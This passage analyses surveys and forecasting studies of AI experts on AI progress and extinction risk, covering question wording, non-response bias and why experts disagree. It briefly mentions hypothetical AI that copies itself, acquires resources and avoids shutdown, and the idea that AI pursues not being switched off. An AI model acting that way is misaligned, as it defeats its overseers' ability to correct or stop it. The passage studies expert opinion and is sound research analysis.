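The panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, it is a useful assistant that does not transform society. They then forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as the average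 expert's probabilities for the scenarios themselves.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected on 14 November, four days after the report came out, that the question's slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress and that panellists could not choose "none of these". The 28% therefore includes anyone who expects even less progress than the slow scenario describes. Later that month, Bouchard added that the answers were not probabilities. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not give the candidate a 55% chance of winning. Another reader worked through the arithmetic and raised the problem with the institute. By early December, the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

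The two quantities are related, but it takes two more numbers to get from one to the other. Let p be a panellist's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and b the share that would choose it anyway if it were not. Then:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

An expected share of 23% is compatible with very different beliefs about AI:

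| Choose "rapid" if it is (a) | Choose "rapid" if it isn't (b) | Probability of rapid progress (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The original wording was correct only for panellists who expected their colleagues to judge unanimously and without error. Even the formula assumes people report an average over the possible outcomes. Someone who is 60% sure of a transformation that nobody could miss might equally well answer 100%, the most likely share.

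The institute asked in this way so that it could score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes in 2030, even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. As a result, the answers mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about other experts. The correction can't repair the data, because some panellists probably answered the question they expected to see. At least one superforecaster has said so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a later wave, in 2026, asked for timelines for a rapid scenario.

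### What a survey report should publish

Bouchard could find the mismatch because the LEAP report printed the full question in an appendix. Any headline number should appear with the exact question wording and a description of what it counts. The LEAP report also contained a second 23%, which did count experts. It was the share who expected AI to score at least 90% on a hard mathematics test by 2030. Some experts forecast exactly 90%, so Murphy and colleagues had to decide how to count them. They averaged the share with those experts and the share without them.

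For forecasts of dates, a report should give the raw answers to each version of the question before showing any curve, and mark where the curve begins to extrapolate. It should also say how the analysts treated answers such as "never", and show the result under more than one pooling rule. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and published the questions and the anonymised answers. Their calculations were harder to repeat because the old code was a set of notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski replaced it with open code, which AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* invites anyone to use for their own analyses.

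Readers also need to see how much individuals disagree. The shaded band in ESPAI's charts shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, so it narrowed in 2023 simply because more people took part. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart, so Adamczewski shades the middle half instead. For the merged question, that half runs from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103.

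## Who answers, and who does not

ESPAI's 2023 invitation reached 18,459 researchers, of whom 2,778 replied. The headline 5% describes AI researchers in general only if the 15,681 who did not reply hold roughly the same views as those who did.

Survey organisers first choose a sampling frame, the list of people to invite, and this choice causes errors separate from those caused by people declining. An engineer at an AI company who never publishes wasn't on ESPAI's list, so even a 100% response rate would have left that engineer out. Only a different list can fix this. If the list is good but mainly worried people reply, the organisers need more replies or some way to learn about the people who didn't reply.

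### The choice of list

Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to take their survey in 2012 and 2013, and the results show how much the choice of whom to invite can matter. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Another had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The third was made up of members of the Greek AI association, and the fourth was the hundred most-cited living authors in AI.

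| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Average chance of an "extremely bad" impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| General intelligence conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% |

The headline figure would have been 8% if the list had included only the most-cited authors, and 24% if it had included only the people from the general intelligence conferences.

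The combined 18% also depends on who replied. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the attendees knew who was asking. The attendees were 36% of the people invited but supplied 68% of the replies. If each group were weighted by the number of people invited, the average would be about 12%.

ESPAI's list has changed less. The 2022 round covered only two of the 2023 round's six venues. When Grace and colleagues compared authors from those two conferences with authors from the four added venues, the groups' dates differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for FAOL. Adding more academic machine learning venues changed the answers little, whereas in the older survey a group that had gathered to discuss general AI answered very differently from the rest.

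O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, used a much wider list. They identified 165,226 authors from 43,325 papers posted in four AI categories of the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and wrote to 99,516 of those authors, chosen at random. The list includes scientists in other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI.

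*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed specialists in AI risk using a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Each of the 272 panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. On average, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. More than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion would count as a catastrophe.

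Concern about AI could have influenced both who joined this panel and who rated each risk. The panellists had chosen to work on AI risk, and some had put themselves forward through a public form. Each rated the severity only of risks in which they claimed expertise, so the danger from AI-assisted weapons was judged by those who knew, and perhaps worried, most about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The panel may still be right, since judging such risks takes specialist knowledge, but its figures do not measure the opinion of AI researchers in general, who tend to be less worried than safety specialists.

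In September 2026, staff of AI companies publicly volunteered estimates such as the "more than 10%" in the CBS News headline. These estimates have no sampling frame, so nobody can say whom they represent.

### Comparing response rates

| Survey | People invited | Replies used | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
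| Müller and Bostrom | 549 | 170 | 31% |
| Saeri and colleagues, traceable invitations only | 826 | 163 | 20% |

AI Impacts contrasts ESPAI's 15% response rate with 4% for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, but these rates are not quite comparable. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started their survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the 4% counts only the 4,260 who finished and ticked "yes" on the consent form. ESPAI's 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question, and excludes 1,607 e-mail addresses that didn't work from the total. If we count finished surveys as a share of all addresses in both cases, the rates are 13% for ESPAI and 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues, so ESPAI's rate was about two and a half times as high, rather than four times.

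The Delphi study has no overall response rate because 109 of its panellists came through a public form or professional networks, and nobody knows how many other people saw the invitation and ignored it. About a fifth of the panel also dropped out before the end of the third round. This can make agreement look stronger than it is, because answers converge when dissenters leave, not only when panellists change their minds.

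Effort and money explain part of the differences. The ESPAI team announced its survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and paid each respondent $50. It had first offered the money to a random 5% of addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied substantially more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. O'Donovan and colleagues sent two reminders and paid nothing.

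A higher response rate is less reassuring than it seems, though. The error that non-response causes in an average is:

error = share who did not reply × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

ESPAI's respondents put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome at 9% on average. If the 85% who did not reply would have averaged 5%, the error is 0.85 × 4, or 3.4 percentage points, and the average for everyone is 5.6%. With twice the response rate and the same difference in opinion, the error would still be 2.8 points. The error depends mostly on the difference in opinion, which the response rate does not measure.

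AI Impacts defends ESPAI's 15% response rate by comparing it with a review of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the team ran the survey carelessly, but it doesn't show that the respondents are typical of their field.

### Between 7% and 92%

Without assumptions about the people who did not reply, we can learn very little from the survey about researchers as a whole. On the plainest extinction question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. Since only 15% of the researchers replied, those respondents make up 0.15 × 0.47, or 7%, of everyone the survey reached. The true share could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the nonrespondents agree with them, to 92%, if all of them do.

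To narrow this range, suppose that people who hold a view reply k times as often as people who don't. If their share among respondents is s, their share among everyone on the list is:

true share = s / (s + k(1 − s))

For example, if 20 of 100 worried researchers and 10 of 100 unworried researchers reply, then k is 2 and two-thirds of the respondents are worried. Applying the formula to two-thirds gives the true share, one half.

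On the headline question about HLMI's long-run impact, 58% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. These are the shares among all researchers on the list for different values of k:

| k | Would give at least 5% | Would give at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 66% | 47% |
| 1 (no bias) | 58% | 38% |
| 1.4 | 49% | 30% |
| 2 | 41% | 23% |
| 3 | 31% | 17% |
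| 5 | 22% | 11% |

The median for all researchers falls below 5% once k reaches about 1.4. A small difference in response rates would be enough. The survey would have produced the same results if 17% of the researchers who would answer 5% or more had replied, compared with 13% of the others.

The median could just as easily be too low. On the plainest extinction question, if people who put the chance below 10% were only 13% more likely to reply than the rest, the median for everyone invited would be 10% instead of the reported 5%. Respondents favour round numbers, so the median tends to stay on one and then jump to another.

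The finding that a large minority of researchers is worried is much more secure. Even if the worried replied three times as often as everyone else, 17% of researchers would still give an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. For that share to be as low as 10%, 57% of the worried must have replied, compared with only about 10% of everyone else.

### Did worried researchers reply more often?

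People's views on a subject can affect whether they answer a survey only if they know what the survey is about. ESPAI's invitation did not mention risk. But Müller and Bostrom's letter to the most-cited authors said that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which gave recipients a good idea of the subject.

ESPAI's e-mails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious researcher could have found out more. In 2022, AI Impacts sent some invitations under the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and others under different logos or none. Before reminders, the response rate was 8% to 9% with each combination of logos. Katja Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation varied too, but if the institute's logo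 had strongly attracted worried researchers, the response rates would probably have shown it.

People could also leave once they saw the questions. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so few of them can have left because of the extinction questions. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering. They could in principle have changed the result, since about 420 more answers below 5% would have pushed the headline median under 5%. That is unlikely, because nearly all of them would have had to answer below 5%. They could also see only the first three pages of questions, and extinction first came up on the third.

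Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people with a first degree from Asia at 84%.

Correcting for these differences would hardly change the results. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of either group. The median probability of extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5% or more, almost the same share as for all respondents, though it was only 48% among people with twenty or more years in their field. Researchers with Asian first degrees made up 39% of the HLMI sample,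 and would have made up about 46% if they had responded at a normal rate. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so correcting their share would bring the combined date forward by less than a year. Their median for extinction was 10%, against 5% for Europeans and North Americans, so a fairer sample would show slightly more concern about extinction.

This check is limited because researchers' websites list their employers and papers but rarely include their estimates of the probability of extinction. Adjusting for employer and sex removes the bias only if, for instance, the women in industry who replied have similar views to the women in industry who did not. The check also shows that response rates can easily differ by a factor of 1.4, since men replied about one and a half times as often as women, and the gap between academia and industry was at least as large. A k of 1.4 for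 worry about AI would be quite believable if the invitation had made the subject clear. The best reason to think k was lower is that the invitation was vague.

### Refusals on principle

Some researchers refuse to answer surveys because of their views on the subject. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy and theory conference. He told Müller and Bostrom that even drawing up such a questionnaire "is biased and is a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom had asked people to reply even if they thought the exercise futile, and the form had a "never" box for those who expected no HLMI. Only 4% of respondents ticked it when asked for the year by which HLMI would be as likely as not to exist. That share would have been higher if Dreyfus and others who shared his view had responded.

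Müller and Bostrom then tried to find out what the majority who had not responded thought. They picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy and theory conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal e-mail to answer. Three did, two of them from the most-cited group, and those two expected HLMI earlier than their group had on average. The third, from the conference, gave a year for an even chance of HLMI that was 9 years before that group's average but 55 years after its median. A few very late dates had pulled the average well above the median.

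Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected high-level machine intelligence later, but they admit that three answers are too few to be confident. They also compared only dates, so the comparison can't show whether non-respondents were less worried about the consequences. The three who answered a personal e-mail may also think differently from the 25 who still didn't, who probably included the firmest objectors.

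In 2024, AI Impacts added a link that let people say why they were declining. Of the tens of thousands invited, twelve used it. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research; one, for example, feared it would help campaigns to slow AI down. Suppose that the same share of ESPAI's non-respondents in 2023, one in six, had refused on such grounds, that all of them would have put an "extremely bad" outcome below 5%, and that the remaining non-respondents thought like the respondents. Then 49.6% of all researchers would have given it at least 5%, and the median would be just below 5%. If the share were one in ten, which Grace already considers unlikely, the median would stay at 5%. Two people out of twelve are very weak evidence either way, and people with a grievance are more likely to use a link for giving reasons.

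A better test would be to pay some people much more than 50 dollars, as AI Impacts suggests, which would bring in researchers who normally don't reply. If the organisers choose at random who gets the larger offer, the two groups start out alike, so any difference between their answers beyond chance must come from the people whom the extra money persuaded. The experiment would need to be large. ESPAI's paid pilot group had about 1,000 members, and even if a fifth of them replied, 200 answers would be enough to detect only a big difference.

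### People who had hardly thought about it

AI Impacts' strongest argument against bias comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10% answered "a great deal", which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI safety. Many more were interested, however. By the paper's count, 1,113 people had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" and 621 "a little" or "very little". (This breakdown contains an error somewhere. It has 71% of the first group giving an "extremely bad" outcome more than 10%, although the paper also reports that group's median as 5%.)

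The median for extinction was still 5% among respondents who had thought little about AI risk, for whom it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Such people are unlikely to take a fifteen-minute survey to raise the alarm about AI. So even if ESPAI attracted far too many people who were especially interested in AI risk and more worried about it, they did not produce the 5%, because it remains when we leave them out.

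The 5% is harder to interpret when it comes from someone who can't remember ever thinking about the question. People do answer questions they have no opinion on. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about a Public Affairs Act that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. An AI researcher who has never considered extinction but has to fill in a percentage may reason that it is unlikely but not impossible, and write 5%.

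The two readings are compatible. If people choose 5% on the spot, whoever they are, then it hardly matters which of them reply, and the survey gives a good picture of what researchers would say. For the same reason, their answers would contain very little information about AI, so W would be small in the four-part model.

ESPAI's published data allow a partial test of whether people who had hardly thought about the subject made up their answers. If they did, the wording should have influenced them more than it influenced the others. For example, the question about humans' inability to control AI should have raised their answers by more. Asking the same people again a month later would be a better test, because a considered view should change less than an improvised one.

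### Forecasters or a cross-section of the field

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for forecasts. They write that ESPAI treats its respondents as if they had privileged access to the future, and that such surveys "mask the uncertainty and diversity that normally characterises scientific research". The team explains in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it valued researchers' views as evidence of current perceptions of risk, not as predictions.

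ESPAI's respondents disagree a great deal, and it is mostly the headlines that reduce their answers to one number. But asking researchers for the probability of extinction can't show whether extinction is their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. About 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Only 3% named existential risk.

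The 3% figure for existential risk is compatible with ESPAI, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Worries about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (2%) and disempowerment (1%) were counted separately. Adding these to the existential risk figure gives about 12% at most, because one answer could fall into several categories.

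Non-response also affects the 3%, perhaps in the opposite direction. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that their respondents were more interested than most in questions like theirs, which were largely about AI's effects on society and who is responsible for them. If people whose main worry is existential risk replied a third as often as everyone else, their true share would be 10%.

Who replies to a survey matters more when the answers are used to measure researchers' perceptions than when they are used as forecasts. Ten people who are unlike the rest of their field can still make an accurate forecast. But a claim that 3% of AI researchers worry most about existential risk describes all AI researchers, so its accuracy depends on the views of the 96% whose answers are missing.

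The same goes for the majority in favour of slowing or stopping frontier AI development that Sandle reported in November 2026. A narrow majority is especially sensitive to who replies. A 55% majority among respondents, for example, would be a minority in the field if supporters were about a quarter more likely to answer than opponents.

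## Why experts with the same information disagree

If every researcher on ESPAI's list had replied, the answers would still have ranged from almost zero to near certainty. Some of that spread must come from people knowing different things, and their answers should move closer together once they talk. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from identical probabilities and know each other's current estimates must end up with the same estimate, as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains. But real people may start from different probabilities.

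Bayes's rule shows what happens when they don't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

Suppose Ann puts the chance of an AI disaster at 0.1% and Ben puts it at 20%. Both then learn of a finding that they agree is three times as likely if a disaster is coming as if it isn't. Ann's estimate rises to 0.3% and Ben's to 43%. They agree on the strength of the new evidence, but Ben's odds are still about 250 times Ann's.

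In the four-part model, two people who share all their evidence have the same W, and if they answer the same question, they also have the same F. Any remaining disagreement comes from noise or from D, their lasting dispositions. A lasting disposition isn't necessarily a fault, since it may just as easily be a sound lesson from history as a mood.

People can also differ in how they turn ignorance into a number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die. You know that one side has a star, and three others may have one. If someone asks how confident you are of rolling a star, 1/6 is a reasonable answer. If they ask how possible a star is, you might say 4/6. Two experts who interpret a question about AI risk in these two ways could give answers that differ by a factor of four without disagreeing about any fact.

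Disagreement between whole groups of experts has three main explanations. Specialists may have better information, they may have entered the field because they were already worried, or they may be people who give high risk estimates for any danger.

### Four months of argument

The XPT tested whether argument would close such a gap. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that 169 people forecast dozens of risks from June to October 2022. They worked first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. Finally, each team reviewed another team's forecasts and reasons. The institute gave prizes for good written explanations.

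Forecasts about 2100 couldn't be scored for accuracy, so the long-range questions used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other participants would forecast, and those who did this best got the highest scores.

| Median chance that AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Human extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
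| Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| The death of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but their estimate for 2100 was only 8 times as high. Extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. A small group of general existential-risk experts gave a median of 4.75% for extinction by 2100.

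Individuals within the groups disagreed far more than the medians suggest. Seven people answered exactly zero for 2100. Among the other superforecasters and AI experts, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that arguing with each other changed few participants' minds, even among the most active. One reason may be that many participants barely argued. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and reading hastily written notes from mostly anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

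Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that by 2070 there is AI that can replace human labour cheaply or transform the economy as profoundly. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

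The evidence for a general disposition to give high estimates is better. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, where knowledge of AI is little help. The nuclear experts' median for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, about 7 times the superforecasters' 0.074%, which is close to the factor of 8 for AI. The AI gap is much larger in percentage points, but as a ratio it looks like the usual gap between people who study a danger and people who don't. Specialists may know more about their own subject than outsiders do, but that doesn't explain why the same individuals gave high estimates for all of these dangers.

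Selection also played a part. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the call for participants, appeared on the effective altruism forum and included questions about applicants' views on existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that treats AI risk as a major cause. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were therefore a very different group from ESPAI's respondents.

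Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when no outcome could soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts, a natural mistake for anyone whose colleagues share their worries.

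Participants who were good at predicting the others' forecasts, which is called reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts on this measure gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the superforecasters' median, but this is weak evidence because the top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

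The groups agreed more about what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, both gave the largest share to AI.

### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together and have to state each other's views fairly. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

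The participants read background material, debated on a forum and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, rather than anything the sceptics had said.

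At the end of the collaboration, each side could list the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the ones the other side gave for itself. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed an exception. The concerned group's own list began with the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics left it out when they summarised the concerned group's case. The sceptics' own list began with the opposite argument, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Each side treated its own expectation as the default and wanted the other to justify every step.

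The institute attributes this to different world views. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of AI behaving dangerously in practice.

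The lack of movement is weaker evidence of fixed dispositions than it seems. The institute recruited sceptics from people who had stayed below 1% after months of argument in the XPT, which excluded anyone the XPT had persuaded. Changing sides also seems to be rare in adversarial collaborations on any subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that few of the scholars it surveyed had abandoned their original theory, though about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, while 24% said they hadn't and 41% said it was complicated.

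### What news would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change the participants' estimates for 2100. They chose a few dozen from about 250 ideas. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how large they would consider the risk if it happened.

One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic thought this was 1% likely, but would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant thought it was 25% likely and would hardly change their estimate, because they already expected AI to become dangerous. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides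 from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

The figure is small partly because of arithmetic, so it doesn't show that evidence hardly matters to these people. A consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they may hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who says 0.1% can't think it more than 10% likely that they will one day say 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Sceptics must therefore expect to stay sceptical, even if the evaluator finding such a model would change their minds at once. The institute also asked about each event separately, so several events together might close more of the gap.

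Some events would push the sides further apart. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that global economic growth would exceed 15% in some year by 2070 was 43%, while the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant. The participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four saw no difference. Some reasoned that AI powerful enough to produce such growth would be dangerous, and others reasoned that if AI was doing so much useful work, people must have it under control.

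Participants' forecasts depended heavily on what their own peers thought. The median sceptic would go to 1% if superforecasters as a group changed their minds about AI risk, and to 0.02% if they didn't. The median concerned participant would go to 6% if respected researchers on AI alignment changed their minds, and to 32% if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect those they trust to change their minds only when they learn something important. This is sensible for each person, but it means that the judgments of the eleven concerned experts aren't independent, because if the researchers they trust are wrong, all eleven probably will be too.

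### Gloom or a sense of pace?

The disagreement was mostly about how soon AI would do serious harm and whether anyone would survive. Both groups thought it likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group). Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, but the concerned group put most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

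These answers count against the idea that the concerned group were simply more pessimistic. The sceptics gave a higher median probability, 4% against 2%, to one bad outcome, a large drop in human well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI. If temperament divided the groups, the difference was more likely in their sense of how fast the world can change than in general pessimism. Someone who expects slow change will give a low probability of extinction this century but may still give a high one for the next thousand years.

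The old management studies could compare managers' ratings with measured traits such as tolerance for ambiguity, but the institute didn't test the participants' personalities. It noticed that the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering e-mails, and suggested they might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experience.

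### Have specialists seen something others missed?

Specialists may give higher numbers because they have read arguments that most AI researchers haven't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited, on how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew it only by name. (The paper's abstract has 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match its own results.)

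People who knew the idea better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the differences in opinion. Much of this weak correlation could come from the ten or so respondents who were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are worried. Worry may also lead to familiarity, since worried people have more reason to read about safety.

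Field also ran an experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not clearly enough to rule out chance, and the warnings shifted them no more than the magazine article did. This is weak evidence against the view that most researchers would worry if someone explained the arguments to them, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 for each text.

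Ignorance is less likely to account for the doubts of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain the idea. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that predicting a break with the past takes a more complicated argument than pointing to history. Another agreed, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and took the fact that the sceptics hadn't changed their minds as a strong sign that the case for high risk isn't good enough. Both have a point. Superforecasters have shown that relying on history works for questions about the next year or two, but nobody has tested whether it works for a technology without precedent.

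Staff at AI companies do have information that others lack. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI might take over AI research and improve itself faster and faster. Academics doubted this explosive growth more than researchers at the leading companies did. This may be because company researchers work with unreleased models, or because people who believe in explosive growth are more eager to join such companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable research systems to themselves, which could widen the information gap.

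### Groups that form around a worry

Selection is easiest to see in groups that people join because of the risk. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the leaders and thinkers who were due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest was the same as the median answer in ESPAI.

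Some of the difference comes from the question, which covered all causes and included disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Expertise could explain the rest, since these people study the subject full-time. But hardly anyone who puts the risk at 0.1% would make a career of preventing it, so a meeting of people who work on prevention would produce a high median even if they had learned nothing about the size of the risk from their work.

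The audience at the 2026 Harvard event allows a better test, because its members differed widely in how much they knew. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before the event, people who knew little about the arguments gave much the same estimates as people who knew a lot. If information had caused the high estimates, the newcomers should have given lower ones. People seem to have come because they were already worried, however much they had read.

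Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the paper, then spoke for 13 minutes and discussed objections with the host for another 35. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 who had known a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

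This result fits the information explanation quite well, since new arguments should move newcomers most. But no comparison group heard a talk by a sceptic, so the shift may only show that people without settled views tend to follow the last speaker they heard. The audience also answered minutes after the talk, and nobody knows whether their new estimates lasted a week.

ESPAI's regional differences don't fit easily under any of the explanations. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median chance of extinction twice as high as Europeans and North Americans did, and expected HLMI sooner. All of them publish at the same venues and can read the same papers, so a difference in technical information is unlikely. They didn't join a movement against AI risk either. It is hard to believe that all Asian-educated researchers share a temperament, but people who grew up with faster economic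 change may expect more of it. Respondents in different countries may also use percentages differently, which would make the gap an effect of the question. Comparing researchers who stayed in Asia with those who moved to America after their first degree would show whether the difference goes with where they studied or where they work now.

### A design that could tell them apart

All these studies began with people who had already chosen their field. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) acknowledge a related problem in *Conditional Trees*, another study by the institute. All their experts were highly concerned and all their superforecasters relatively sceptical, so the study couldn't separate the effect of views on risk from the effects of training or forecasting skill.

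A better study would question students before they specialise, teach a random half of them the arguments on both sides and follow everyone for several years. The explanations predict different results:

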